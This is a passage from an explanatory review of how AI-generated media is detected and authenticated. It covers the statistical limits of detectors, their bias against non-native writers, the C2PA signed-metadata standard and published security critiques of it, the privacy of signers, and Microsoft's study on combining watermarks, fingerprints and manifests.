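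Generators may also become harder to detect because their output is closer to human work. Mikros (2025), in *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics*, cites a study of Japanese text in which a newer OpenAI model wrote more like people than an older one did. *Beyond Detection* (2026) describes a theoretical limit on what any detector can then achieve. The usual form of the bound is

AUC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

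The total variation distance (TV) is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities that a person and a model would produce each possible text. It is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if no text could come from both. At a TV of 0.2, no detector can exceed an AUC of 0.68. The formula does not measure how close human and AI writing actually are, and that distance depends on the amount of text.

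Short passages are difficult to classify mainly because they contain few stylistic clues. Suppose a habit appears in 55% of a model's sentences and 45% of a person's, independently in each sentence. Counting it over 10 sentences gives an AUC of about 0.67, while counting it over 100 gives about 0.92. A detector that uses many clues needs less text, but a one-line comment may still contain too few of them.

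Editing removes clues that detectors rely on or adds misleading ones. For text, Mikros mentions homoglyph substitution, which replaces letters with near-identical ones from another alphabet, so the detector receives different characters but a reader notices nothing. For audio, compression can discard the faint details that separate synthetic from real speech. *Robustness in deepfake speech detection* (Maltby, Wall and colleagues, 2026) tested four pre-trained speech models and found that Wav2Vec2 and WavLM lost much of their accuracy, particularly under MP3-type compression, while HuBERT was comparatively stable.

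The equal error rate of Sharma and Wang's best detector rose from 26.7% on unedited fakes to 48.4% after MP3 compression, but adding white noise to the fakes lowered it to 17.4%. Their benchmark contains processed copies of the synthetic clips but not of the real ones, so the detector may have been responding to the noise instead of the synthesis. The MP3 result has the same weakness, and a test that compressed both real and synthetic clips would be more convincing.

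Developers can add compressed recordings to the training data, but this can make a detector less accurate on cleaner audio. In one experiment that Li, Ahmadiadli and Zhang report, it cut the equal error rate from 30.17% to 7.96% on a test set with transmission effects, but raised it from 2.24% to 6.41% on the cleaner ASVspoof 2019 recordings.

### Microsoft's figures and the base-rate problem

Young and colleagues are more optimistic about images and video under favourable conditions. They "speculate" that accuracy could be around 95% if the detector's developers know the generator and nobody has tried to fool the detector. They base this estimate on Microsoft's own analyses of proprietary detectors. Images are harder to detect when AI has replaced or extended only part of them. For off-the-shelf image detectors, they cite a 2025 study that found precision (the share of flagged images that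 really are AI-generated) below 70% with leading generators and difficult test sets.

The 95% estimate is compatible with the much worse speech results because it concerns different media and assumes a familiar generator, an assumption that Sharma and Wang's benchmark removes. Deliberate attacks lower the figures further. Young and colleagues cite research in which attacks reduced the share of deepfakes caught to below 70%, and in some cases below 30%. In Microsoft's own experiments, training a detector on attack images cut the attackers' success rate from 41% to 2%, though the company expects such training to help mainly against less sophisticated attackers.

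Even a detector that achieves 95% may produce flags that nobody should act on alone. Imagine that a platform checks one million items, of which 5% are AI-made, and that the detector catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

| | AI-made | Not AI-made | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 47,500 | 47,500 | 95,000 |
| Not flagged | 2,500 | 902,500 | 905,000 |
| Total | 50,000 | 950,000 | 1,000,000 |

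Half of all flags are wrong. In general,

precision = π*t* / (π*t* + (1 − π)*f*)

where π is the share of items that are AI-made, *t* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the false positive rate. With *f* at 0.1% and everything else unchanged, 98% of flags would be right. A detector usually has to miss more AI content to get there.

The formula also shows why a detector's precision on a benchmark does not carry over to a platform. If half the images in a test were AI-made, a precision of 70% would mean the detector flagged AI images about 2.3 times as often as real ones. On the imaginary platform, only about 11% of that detector's flags would be correct.

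Young and colleagues worry most about the mistakes of good detectors. People trust a tool more when it is usually right, so the fakes it misses are likely to do the most harm. In the example, an unflagged item has only about a 0.3% chance of being AI-made, but 2,500 fakes still got through, and a forger needs only one of them to be convincing.

A detector's correct result can also mislead people. Someone could use an image generator to make a synthetic picture similar to a real photograph, then publicise the detector's result for the synthetic picture to discredit the original. Young and colleagues argue that only a digital signature on the original can reliably protect against this. They would give detectors to trusted partners, limit the number of queries and withhold the confidence scores that would help attackers.

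### What detectors and watermarks can each do

Detectors can examine content from models that do not mark their output, so Young and colleagues see them as the main defence against malicious use of open models, and as a last resort when other methods have failed. Detectors can also help a company show that its own model did not make a file.

The advantage of a watermark is that its false positive rate can be calculated. At the green-red scheme's rate of about 3 in 100,000, a test would wrongly flag about 29 of the 950,000 non-AI items in the example. But it would find none of the AI items from unmarked models. A detector's false positive rate cannot be guaranteed in the same way and may differ sharply between groups of writers.

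### Bias against non-native writers

The best-known evidence that detectors misclassify non-native English writers more often comes from a 2023 study by Liang and others at Stanford. They ran seven detectors on 91 essays written for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged about 61% of these essays as AI-generated, but they made few mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. This is probably because many detectors treat predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language often use a smaller vocabulary. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the wording of the TOEFL essays, the share flagged fell to about 12%, even though AI had now altered the text.

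Some later tests did not find this bias. Turnitin, which sells a detector to schools and universities, tested its own product and reported no significant difference between native and non-native writers for documents of at least 300 words. Researchers at ETS, the organisation behind the TOEFL, built detectors for essays from the GRE, a graduate admissions test. In 2024 they reported near-perfect accuracy and no evidence of bias against non-native speakers. Their detectors had the advantage of being trained on the same kind of essay they were tested on.

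Together, the studies suggest that the bias depends on the detector, its training data and the length of the text. They do not show that other detectors are unbiased. Mikros's review still lists high false positive rates for non-native writers among the main limits of text detection, and considers the problem under the Daubert standard, which has US federal judges weigh a technique's known or potential error rate.

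A detector's overall false positive rate can be low even when its rate for one group is high. Suppose a detector checks essays by 1,000 honest students, 100 of whom are non-native speakers, and wrongly flags 10% of the non-native speakers and 1% of the others. Its overall false positive rate is only 1.9%, but 10 of the 19 students it wrongly flags are non-native speakers.

### Questions the surveys leave open

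Researchers do not agree on what a text detector should detect. *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) finds no consistent definition of "LLM-generated text" and points out that people edit AI drafts and pick up writing habits from the models they use. Benchmarks that compare wholly human text with wholly AI text do not establish how a detector should classify a student's own essay after a chatbot has corrected its grammar. Young and colleagues expect it to be similarly difficult to separate cosmetic AI improvements to photographs from edits that change their meaning.

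Mixed content is also technically harder to detect. In Li, Ahmadiadli and Zhang's survey, one detector had an equal error rate of 0.49% when deciding whether a recording contained any synthetic speech, but 9.24% when deciding which segments were synthetic. A court or newspaper would often need to know which words someone had changed.

Coverage of languages and speaking styles remains limited. *Human or Machine?* calls for more varied text collections and for detectors that work across languages without great expense. Alethary and Aliwy found that existing tools favour English and offer little support for Arabic. For speech, *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* reported in January 2026 that the main benchmarks contained nothing from the newest generators. Sharma and Wang have since filled part of that gap, but their real recordings come from audiobooks and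 parliamentary speech. Detectors still need better tests on laughter, whispering and live calls, where they cannot wait for the whole recording.

Le and colleagues want developers to publish their trained models and to keep updating detectors as new generators appear. Only about 30% of the developers they reviewed had published their models. They also propose combining sound, images, language and metadata in one system. Young and colleagues add that detectors should explain their predictions, and Mikros wants explanations that go beyond a choice between "human" and "AI". Without an explanation, a person whose work is wrongly flagged as AI-generated has little to dispute except a score.

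## Signed metadata and the critiques of C2PA

Signed metadata gives people a record with a signer and a list of edits, which is more to examine than a detector's score. The leading standard, C2PA, combines Adobe's earlier Content Authenticity Initiative with Project Origin, an earlier joint effort by the BBC and Microsoft. The partners came together in 2021. In October 2023, Leica released the M11-P, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes as the first consumer camera to support the standard. Version 2.4 of the specification came out in April 2026.

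### How a camera signs a photograph

When a photographer takes a picture with a C2PA camera, the camera's software first writes a set of *assertions*, which are statements about the picture. The C2PA (2025) lists 20 standard types and lets toolmakers add their own. Every manifest must contain at least an "actions" assertion, which records what the signer did to the file (in this case, creating it), and a "hard binding", which holds a cryptographic hash of the picture.

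The software then hashes every assertion, lists the hashes in a record called the *claim*, and signs the claim:

claim = (H(*a*₁), H(*a*₂), …, H(*a*ₙ))

σ = Sign(*sk*, claim)

Here *a*₁ to *a*ₙ are the assertions, H is the hash function and *sk* is the secret key. If someone changes a pixel, the picture no longer matches the hash in the hard binding. If they update that hash, the hard binding no longer matches the claim. If they update the claim too, the signature no longer verifies.

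The signature comes with a certificate in the standard X.509 format. Since version 2.0, in January 2024, the C2PA has kept its own trust list of approved certificate authorities. According to the C2PA, these authorities may issue certificates only to products that have passed its conformance programme. Applicants describe their product's security, including how it creates and stores keys, and the certificate records which of two assurance levels the product reached. In a blog post, Goedecke counted only 26 certificates on the trust list in mid-2026.

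Certificates expire, so the camera can have an outside timestamp authority sign a hash of the signature together with the current time. The timestamp shows that the signature existed while the certificate was still valid. A camera with no internet connection has to skip this step, but someone can add a timestamp later if the certificate hasn't expired. Without a timestamp, the manifest becomes invalid when the certificate expires.

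### From the camera to the newspaper

When the photographer crops the picture, its hash no longer matches the camera's manifest. An editing program that supports C2PA therefore checks the camera's manifest, records the result, and makes a new manifest that lists the original as a "parent" and the crop as an action. If the photographer pasted in a boat from another picture, that picture would be a "component". A prompt typed into an AI editing tool would be an "input".

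The newspaper then adds a third manifest under its own name. IPTC keeps a list of verified news publishers for this purpose, which includes Agence France-Presse (AFP) and the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. A reader's software, called a validator, can now check the published file:

1. It hashes the picture and compares the result with the newest hard binding.
2. It hashes the assertions and compares the results with the claim.
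3. It verifies the signature on the claim.
4. It traces the certificate to a trust list.
5. It confirms that the certificate was valid at the time in the timestamp.
6. It may also check whether the authority has revoked the certificate, for example because a thief copied the key.

The reader does not have the uncropped original, so the validator can't recompute the original's hash. The camera's manifest is still readable, but the reader has to trust the editing program's claim that the published picture came from the photograph the camera signed.

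If all the checks pass, someone with the newspaper's key signed these assertions, and nobody has since changed them or the protected parts of the file. A valid signature proves nothing more, and even this assumes that the key is still secret. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) overstates this when it describes the standard as assurance that the signed information "is accurate", which the C2PA itself says it does not judge. The history may also be incomplete because, as *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out, a signature cannot reveal events that nobody recorded. If the photographer had removed a road sign in a program without C2PA support, the newspaper could still sign the result, and the reader would be relying on the newspaper's own checks.

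### What a missing manifest means

Most genuine photographs have no manifest, because signing is optional and platforms strip metadata. Let *s* be the share of genuine photographs that someone signs and *k* the share of manifests that survive until a reader sees the picture. If fakes never carry a valid camera manifest, finding none multiplies the odds that a picture is fake by

1 / (1 − *sk*)

If *s* were 20% and *k* were 10%, both invented values, the odds would rise by a factor of only 1.02, which is practically no evidence. If both were 95%, the odds would rise about tenfold. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* concludes, without a calculation, that a missing manifest can count as evidence against a picture only if people sign nearly everything, real and synthetic, and platforms preserve the records.

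If signing became the norm, people with older cameras, or good reasons not to sign, would look suspect. *Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) compares this shift to the web's move from HTTP to HTTPS, after which unencrypted sites began to look suspect. *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* (Kaye and Dixon, 2025) warns that the absence of C2PA data can itself lower trust in content.

Platforms largely determine how useful the C2PA standard is. For *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), The Washington Post made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it carried Content Credentials, and posted it to eight platforms with the default settings. All eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was "altered or synthetic", in a description they had to click to open. One video is too few to estimate how often credentials survive, but the result suggests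 that platforms normally removed them in October 2025, even those run by companies on the C2PA's steering committee.

Other tests have measured whether platforms label AI-generated content, rather than whether manifests survive. In its first audit, also in October 2025, the publication Indicator found correct labels on 169 of 516 AI-generated posts across five platforms. Its *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* (March 2026) tested more than 200 images and videos that Indicator made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of them, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Some failures began with the generator, since Meta, another steering committee member, did not seem to attach Content Credentials to output from its meta.ai service. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled everything made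 with OpenAI's models, according to IPTC.

A platform can read a manifest, add a label and then delete the manifest. The label helps people on that platform, but anyone who downloads the picture has nothing to check unless a watermark or fingerprint leads them to a stored copy of the manifest. Platform totals do not show how many manifests survive. When TikTok joined its steering committee in July 2026, the C2PA (2026) announced that TikTok had labelled more than 3 billion items, but that figure combines Content Credentials, watermarks and labels that creators added themselves.

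### The case against the specification

A manifest that survives may still deserve less trust than it gets. In April 2026, Golaszewski and colleagues published a critique of C2PA based on what they describe as its first comprehensive independent security analysis. Most of them work at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC), and one works at the US National Security Agency (NSA). Fifteen months earlier, the NSA, the Australian Signals Directorate (2025) and allied agencies had issued guidance that favoured Content Credentials.

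The team studied version 2.2 of the specification, several validators and an early version of the conformance programme, then followed the changes up to version 2.4. Golaszewski and colleagues judge the system against five goals. The C2PA claims only the first two, and the team considers the other three essential:

- **Claim integrity:** validators can detect tampering with the credentials.
- **Weak file integrity:** validators can detect changes to the protected parts of the file.
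- **Timestamp agreement:** the signing tool and the validator agree on the time.
- **Validator consistency:** validators with the same version and trust lists give the same answer.
- **Strong file integrity:** validators can detect a change to any part of the file.

They conclude that C2PA achieves none of them.

A formal analysis of C2PA, which used a mathematical model of the protocol to look for attacks, found a problem with timestamps. The timestamp covers the signature, but the signed data doesn't refer to the timestamp, so an attacker can replace the timestamp. Validators then displayed the altered date without a warning. An honest timestamp authority certifies only the current time, so a replacement should only make a signature look newer. Even so, a flood picture signed last year could appear to have been signed last week. The fault is in the specification, because a tool that follows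 it exactly is still vulnerable. The researchers propose putting evidence of the time inside a signed assertion.

Revoked certificates are a more serious problem. In September 2025, PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III's C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* reported that a new Nikon camera could be made to sign a picture it should have rejected. Adam Horshack, the photographer who found the flaw, used it to sign an AI image. Nikon suspended the service and, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*, decided to revoke every certificate it had issued. Months later, Golaszewski's team ran Horshack's image through two conforming validators. Adobe's validator reported that the signature was valid and the other reported that it was invalid, but neither showed that the certificate had been revoked.

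Nikon made the original mistake, but the image could still pass validation because the specification makes revocation checks optional for privacy reasons. The specification also permits only one way to check, in which the validator queries the certificate authority about a particular certificate. That query can reveal to the authority what someone is viewing. Golaszewski and colleagues propose that validators instead download a list of all revoked certificates and check it privately, but the specification forbids this.

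The C2PA prefers to record the certificate's status when a tool signs the file. This protects readers' privacy and catches certificates that the authority has already revoked. It would not have caught Horshack's image, because the certificate was still valid when the camera signed it.

Other images also passed one validator and failed another, and validators sometimes disagreed on whether AI had made an image. The team traces this partly to manifests that lack basic information, such as a version number, and partly to rules that leave validators too much freedom. Better software would help, but two validators can follow the same loose rule and still reach different answers.

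The specification also lets a signer exclude parts of a file from the hash. Google's Pixel 10 Pro puts its GPS data in such an excluded range. Golaszewski's team changed the location in one of its photographs, and a conforming validator did not detect the change and displayed the false location. Buchanan's *How to Hack Time, With C2PA* (October 2026) used exclusions to undermine timestamps as well. Buchanan published a doctored picture of a lottery ticket, with credentials that appeared to show that the winning numbers were on the ticket hours before the draw. None of the validators Buchanan could find flagged anything unusual.

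The two critics disagree on the remedy. Golaszewski and colleagues say that exclusions exist to let people remove private details later. They would instead protect the entire file and use extra signatures for redaction. Buchanan says exclusions exist mainly for a technical reason. For example, a PNG image contains checksums that software must correct after inserting the signature, so the signature cannot easily cover them. Buchanan would have the C2PA specify which parts of each file format a signer may exclude, and require validators to enforce the limits. This looks more workable than a ban, and it would have stopped both attacks if signers were not allowed to exclude location data.

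The expiry problem is at least partly due to how people use C2PA. An unchanged image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later. US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months. The C2PA maintains that validators can accept a manifest indefinitely, even after its certificate expires, but this requires a trusted timestamp. Signers who need a long-lasting record can add a timestamp, although the specification lets tools omit it, and users may not notice until validation fails.

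The last finding concerns the conformance programme, which the C2PA presents as assurance that products create and validate its data correctly. Golaszewski and colleagues object that the programme sets no security requirements for validators and relies largely on companies' reports about themselves, with no source code review or functional testing. Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025), notes from a presentation on the programme, supports part of this objection. The first phase relied on self-assertion because audits were complex and the organisers wanted to launch quickly. Even the highest assurance level does not rule out forgery on an insecure phone. Buchanan (2026), in *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, published an AI image that validated as an unedited photograph from Google's camera app, which has the top assurance rating.

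### Replies, and how far the critique holds

The C2PA does not appear to have replied directly to the April critique. In September 2025 it answered earlier critics by arguing that X.509 certificates are a proven technology, used for decades in browsers and PDF signatures. It also distinguished flaws in the specification from companies' mistakes in implementing it, which the conformance programme is meant to prevent. Neither argument answers the April critique. Golaszewski and colleagues accept that the underlying cryptography is sound but object to how the C2PA has put it together. A conformance programme cannot stop a validator from skipping revocation checks when the specification allows this.

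Version 2.3 and the Pixel 10 Pro adopted some of the team's suggestions, but the team found that version 2.4 addressed none of its remaining concerns.

The April verdict that C2PA meets none of its goals differs from a February 2026 UMBC summary of the same project, which stated that C2PA did achieve its limited goal of making tampering with assertions evident. The verdict rests on revoked keys. If a validator accepts a key that a forger is known to control, every other guarantee fails. That is correct for files signed with such keys, but if the key is still secret, the hash and signature do detect changes to the protected parts of a file. A newspaper's signature therefore remains good evidence that the newspaper issued a picture, though much weaker evidence of when and where someone took it. The team advises against relying on C2PA for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence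 until the C2PA fixes these problems. That advice seems right for disputes over time and place.

### Who can trace the signer

The more a manifest reveals, the more it helps someone trying to identify its creator. WITNESS, a human rights group that works with video, examines this danger in *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*. According to the summary in *Reclaiming trust together* (2026), WITNESS sets out seven scenarios and three ways harm can arise: misuse of regulation, capture of the system's architecture, and poor implementation.

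Masnick (2026), in *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, quotes a scenario in which a documentary filmmaker's editing software asks for a name, email address and country during setup. By default, the software attaches these details to every exported file, and the option to stop this is in an advanced menu that the filmmaker has never opened. When the filmmaker tries to send a press freedom group a clip of managers confronting workers anonymously, the file includes the filmmaker's name. The software adds the details through an *identity assertion*, an optional extension that the Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion* describes as a way for a named person or organisation to add a signature separate from the tool's own.

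Leaving out a photographer's name may not protect their privacy, because someone who collects months of their manifests could combine times, places and device identifiers into a record of their movements. Checking a file can also leave a trace of who viewed it. WITNESS worries most about governments. A government could legally require journalists to register with a national authority before signing their work, without any change to the C2PA specification.

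Paquin, a researcher at Microsoft, concentrates on the certificate. Even if it contains no name, two pictures signed with the same certificate must come from the same signer, and the authority that issued it can always recognise it. Paquin compares four ways to reduce this:

| Method | Can the public link two pictures? | Can the issuer recognise the signer? | Does the current standard support it? |
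|---|---|---|---|
| A certificate the signer makes | Yes | There is no outside issuer | Yes |
| A new certificate for each picture | No | Yes | Yes |
| Unlinkable (BBS) signatures | No | No | No |
| A zero-knowledge proof about an ordinary certificate | No | No | Only the original signing |

A self-made certificate suits an artist who wants a consistent pseudonym, but it can't show that an outside body vouches for the artist. Google's Pixel 10 uses a new certificate for each picture. BBS signatures let the signer reveal selected facts from a credential, such as membership of AFP's network, while hiding the rest.

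A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about data is true without revealing the data. In Paquin's prototype, the signer uses a normal certificate, then replaces its identifying parts with a proof that a trusted authority issued the certificate and that it was valid at the time. Existing validators cannot read the result.

### Hiding part of a record

C2PA lets an editor delete a sensitive assertion, such as a location, while its hash stays in the signed claim. Anyone can see that something is missing, but not what it was. This protects a photographer in a war zone, but the newspaper can no longer use the signed location to show which country the picture was taken in.

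Awan and Collomosse (2026), in *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, replace the deleted value with a narrower statement about it. Let *V* be the hidden location and *r* a random number. The editor publishes a commitment, *C* = commit(*V*, *r*), which fixes the value without revealing it, and a proof that

there exist *V* and *r* such that *C* = commit(*V*, *r*) and *P*(*V*; θ) is true

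*P* is the condition, for example "within 50 km of the town hall", and θ holds its public details, here the town hall's coordinates and the distance. Proofs that use the exact formula for distance on a globe are slow, so the method uses an approximation. In 99% of tests, its error was at most 36 metres for distances within a city and 1.1 km for distances within a country. On a laptop, making a proof took 0.64 seconds on average and checking it took 0.22 seconds. The same approach can test whether a face matches a registered person without publishing that person's face print, which is relevant to the World Privacy Forum's earlier complaint about biometric data in metadata.

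The proof is only as reliable as the recorded location. It would not help with the Pixel photograph that Golaszewski's team altered, because the camera had left its GPS data outside the signature. Awan and Collomosse also rely on the old hash to connect the proof to the camera's record, but their formal definition above does not require *V* to be the value behind that hash. Without that link, the reader would have to trust the editor to have used the true location.

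### When accountability needs a name

Some signers want to be identified. The World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* describes users who want their identity attached to their work so they can assert their rights as creators. News publishers join IPTC's list because their names give readers a reason to trust a picture. WITNESS accepts that requiring identity can be legitimate in specific cases, but warns that the infrastructure cannot distinguish these cases from abusive ones.

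Anonymity also makes forgery harder to deal with. If a validator can confirm only that a hidden certificate was valid when someone anonymised the file, it can't check whether the authority later revoked that certificate. After a failure like Nikon's, it might have to treat every anonymous picture signed with a certificate from that authority as untrusted. One-use certificates avoid this because the issuer can still recognise and revoke each one, but a court or a hostile government could order the issuer to identify the photographer. Paquin describes a news agency that, for this reason, does not want to be able to identify its own photographers.

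It would be reasonable to name organisations that ask the public to trust them and let individuals prove only that they belong to one. This would suit a photographer who works for an agency, but it would help an eyewitness less if they have no organisation to vouch for them.

### Questions still open

Nobody seems to have measured how many manifests survive ordinary sharing across a large sample of files, platforms and upload methods. The published tests are either very small or count labels rather than surviving manifests. There is also little evidence on whether seeing an intact manifest helps people judge pictures better. In 2024, NIST wanted someone to measure this benefit.

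The C2PA also has to decide how validators should check for revoked certificates without revealing what people view. Downloadable lists would work for ordinary certificates, but a compromised phone that uses a new certificate for every picture could add thousands of entries to a list. Anonymous signatures also need some form of revocation, which Paquin's comparison does not cover.

Paquin raises two remaining questions that are not technical: which facts about a signer should stay visible, and when a signer should have a pseudonym rather than full anonymity. Paquin wants the people affected to debate these questions before the industry settles on one design. For the flood photograph, they would have to decide whether readers need the photographer's name, proof that the photographer works for a known agency, or only proof that the camera was in the town.

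## Microsoft's study of combining the methods

NIST described how a watermark or fingerprint can lead back to a stripped manifest. Collomosse and Parsons (2024), in *To Authenticity, and Beyond!*, proposed using metadata, watermarks and fingerprints together, as the "three pillars" of provenance. Both worked at Adobe, another C2PA founder. They describe how a browser extension could recover a lost manifest:

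1. The extension finds a watermark in the picture and reads an identifier from it.
2. It looks up the identifier in a shared ledger, which gives the address of the repository that holds the manifest.
3. It downloads the manifest, which contains a fingerprint of the original picture.
4. It computes a fingerprint of the picture on the page and compares the two.
5. If they match, it displays the manifest beside the picture.

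The watermark indicates that there is a record to look for. With fingerprints alone, the browser would have to send a query about every picture that lacked a manifest, which would be slow and would reveal what people were viewing. The fingerprint protects against copied watermarks. If someone copies a watermark from one picture into another, its identifier leads to the wrong manifest and the fingerprints do not match.

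The watermark is too small to hold a signed fingerprint, though that would be simpler. TrustMark, the open-source watermark that Collomosse helped develop, holds 100 bits. In one setting, 28 of them correct errors and the other 72 hold the identifier.

Collomosse and Parsons explain how to find a manifest, but not how much to trust the result when the methods disagree. Microsoft's *Media Integrity and Authentication* focuses on that question.

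### The authors and their interest

Young and colleagues carried out the study over several months in 2025. Its twelve authors include Christian Paquin, who compared ways to keep signers anonymous, and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, whose office commissioned the study. Microsoft published the report in February 2026. It does not cover text.

Microsoft co-founded C2PA and, according to its study *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice*, built its first provenance prototype in 2019. It also sells cloud services. The study gives its best rating to C2PA manifests that a company signs in the cloud, so Microsoft has a stake in the result. The technical reasons for that rating are mostly sound, and the study openly discusses C2PA's weaknesses, but nobody outside Microsoft has repeated the analysis.

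### Sixty possible results

The study's central analysis examines possible outcomes in theory and does not measure how often each one occurs. It assumes that a company generates a file and signs it online in a secure data centre, adds a watermark, and stores the manifest and a fingerprint. Someone later runs a checker on a copy.

The manifest check has three possible results: the file has no manifest, it has one whose hash does not match the file, or it has one whose hash matches. The watermark check has five. The checker may be unable to reach the watermark service, or may find no watermark. If it finds one, the watermark may lead to a stored manifest whose hash matches the file, to one whose hash does not match, or to a record that is missing from the store. The fingerprint check has the same five possible results.

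These can be combined in 3 × 5 × 5 = 75 ways, and an appendix lists 60 of them. Each cell in the table below shows how many of the five fingerprint results the appendix includes.

| Watermark result | No manifest | Manifest, hash differs | Manifest, hash matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leads to a matching manifest | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Leads to a manifest that does not match | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Leads to a missing record | 5 | 5 | 4 |
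| Service unavailable | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| No watermark found | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 22 | 22 | 16 |

Young and colleagues do not explain why they left out 15 combinations, but these look self-contradictory. In nine, the watermark leads to a matching manifest, so the file must be an exact copy and should have the same fingerprint as the original. Yet the fingerprint has no match or leads to a different or missing record. In five others, the file's own manifest matches but the watermark leads to one that does not match. In the last, the file's manifest matches, the watermark's record is missing, and the fingerprint leads to a manifest that does not match.

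The omissions are not quite consistent, because the appendix keeps two cases much like the last one, in which the watermark is unreadable or its service is down. Young and colleagues describe the list as illustrative rather than exhaustive, though.

Twenty combinations give high confidence: all 16 in the right-hand column, and the four in the top row where the file's own manifest is missing or does not match. Of the other 40, the study rates ten as low confidence and 18 as lowest. In the remaining 12, the checker cannot assert any provenance.

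The Decoder's *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably* called these results "sobering". But 20 out of 60 counts kinds of outcome, some much more common than others, so it is not a success rate. Young and colleagues expect most files to have no usable record until C2PA is more widespread.

"High confidence" here means only that the file is the one the company signed and that nobody has changed the assertions. Young and colleagues add that the assertions are accurate if Microsoft both generated and signed the file online. Even then, someone may have changed a part of the file that the signer excluded from the hash, as Golaszewski and colleagues did.

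### One picture, three outcomes

Suppose the picture of the flooded street comes from a Microsoft image generator that signs, watermarks and fingerprints its output.

Someone downloads the picture and emails the file to a newspaper. The newspaper's checker finds the manifest, verifies the signature and computes a hash that matches. It then reports high confidence without looking for a watermark.

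**The watermark route.** A website removes the manifest but leaves the rest of the file unchanged. The checker finds no manifest, so it reads the watermark and uses the identifier in it to fetch a stored copy of the manifest. The hash in that copy matches the file, so this result also has high confidence.

If someone takes a screenshot of an image, the watermark is still readable and leads to the right manifest, but the hash does not match. The checker reports low confidence because it can't distinguish an innocent screenshot from one that someone has also edited, for example by changing the name on a shop front.

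In its summary of the study, Microsoft presents the watermark route as a way to validate a "broader volume" of media. It is, but the gain may be small. The route works only when a platform has removed the manifest and left everything else that the hash covers unchanged, and most platforms also recompress pictures. Young and colleagues do not estimate how often platforms remove only the manifest.

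Microsoft's study does not accept a watermark alone as high-confidence evidence. A watermark survives edits, so the picture may have changed since it was signed. Watermark detectors also make errors, and forgers may be able to reproduce the mark. Only a matching hash confirms that the file is an exact copy.

Fingerprints share the first of these weaknesses, since a small edit can change a picture's meaning without changing its fingerprint. They also cost more at scale, partly because reviewers need a stored thumbnail or copy to check matches against. Young and colleagues therefore reserve fingerprints for investigators working on important cases.

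One of their ratings is hard to justify. In several combinations, the fingerprint leads to a stored manifest whose cryptographic hash matches the file, yet they rate the result as low or lowest confidence and call it only a "possible match". When a watermark leads to the manifest, the certainty comes from the same hash comparison, so how the checker found the manifest should not matter. Perhaps Young and colleagues reasoned that an exact copy would still have its watermark, so a missing one suggests an error. That would not explain why they give the same rating when the watermark service is merely unavailable.

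### Making real media look synthetic, and the reverse

A correct result can still mislead people. Young and colleagues use the term "reversal attacks" for attempts to make real media look synthetic or synthetic media look real.

In one of the study's examples, someone uses an AI tool to make a trivial change to a genuine photograph. The tool accurately records the edit and adds its watermark. A site that checks only for the watermark then labels the photograph "AI-generated or modified", and anyone embarrassed by the photograph can cite the label to cast doubt on it. Better cryptography would not help, because no one has forged anything.

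Young and colleagues propose showing people where an image was edited, along with a thumbnail of the original. A reader who sees that the AI changed only a patch of sky can judge that the rest of the scene is real. Social networks could also let users download the full manifest and examine it elsewhere. These displays would help careful readers most, since many people may never look past the label. But the thumbnail could expose a face that an editor had deliberately blurred.

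The opposite attack uses a stolen signing certificate to put a camera's credentials on an AI image. The proposed defence is for validators to keep an up-to-date list of trusted signers and reject certificates known to be stolen. This defence is not yet reliable, as the validators that missed Nikon's revoked certificate show.

In a third example, someone alters the date in a real photograph's unsigned metadata. Young and colleagues want checkers to ignore all unsigned metadata. They worry that California's AI Transparency Act could have the opposite effect, because it requires large platforms to show provenance data in any widely adopted standard format, which might include formats that anyone can edit.

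Platforms also display the same information differently. When Young and colleagues posted one signed AI image to several platforms, LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, showed the credentials automatically. In their examples from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, the AI label appeared after the user chose to disclose the use of AI.

### Why offline signing is weaker

Young and colleagues conclude that a conventional device signing offline cannot support high-confidence results. In a data centre, the administrators have good reason to keep the signing software trustworthy. On a personal computer, the owner is usually the administrator and can replace or modify any program, including the one that writes the manifest. Hardware can stop the owner from copying the secret key, but it does little to stop an unauthorised program from signing with it. A validly signed manifest may therefore contain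 assertions that were false when it was signed.

The suggested remedy is a secure enclave, an isolated part of the device that builds and signs the manifest where other software cannot interfere. The path from the camera sensor to the enclave also needs protection, because an attacker who can feed the enclave false data will still get a valid signature.

Young and colleagues consider this "relatively tractable" on phones, whose operating systems isolate apps from one another and can certify that the signing software is unmodified. But Buchanan's AI image validated as an unedited photograph from Google's camera app, which suggests that phones are harder to secure than Young and colleagues imply.

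Young and colleagues would still show the public a valid manifest from an offline device, with an indication of the lower security level recorded in its certificate. They admit that nobody yet knows how to display this in a way people understand.

This finding means that a synthetic picture made in a data centre can easily qualify for high confidence, while a real photograph from an ordinary camera cannot. Young and colleagues write that the priority should be "certifying reality itself", but their method currently works best for synthetic content. They also recognise that some of the people who most need to certify their footage work in places with poor or no internet access.

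### How often can a checker find the manifest?

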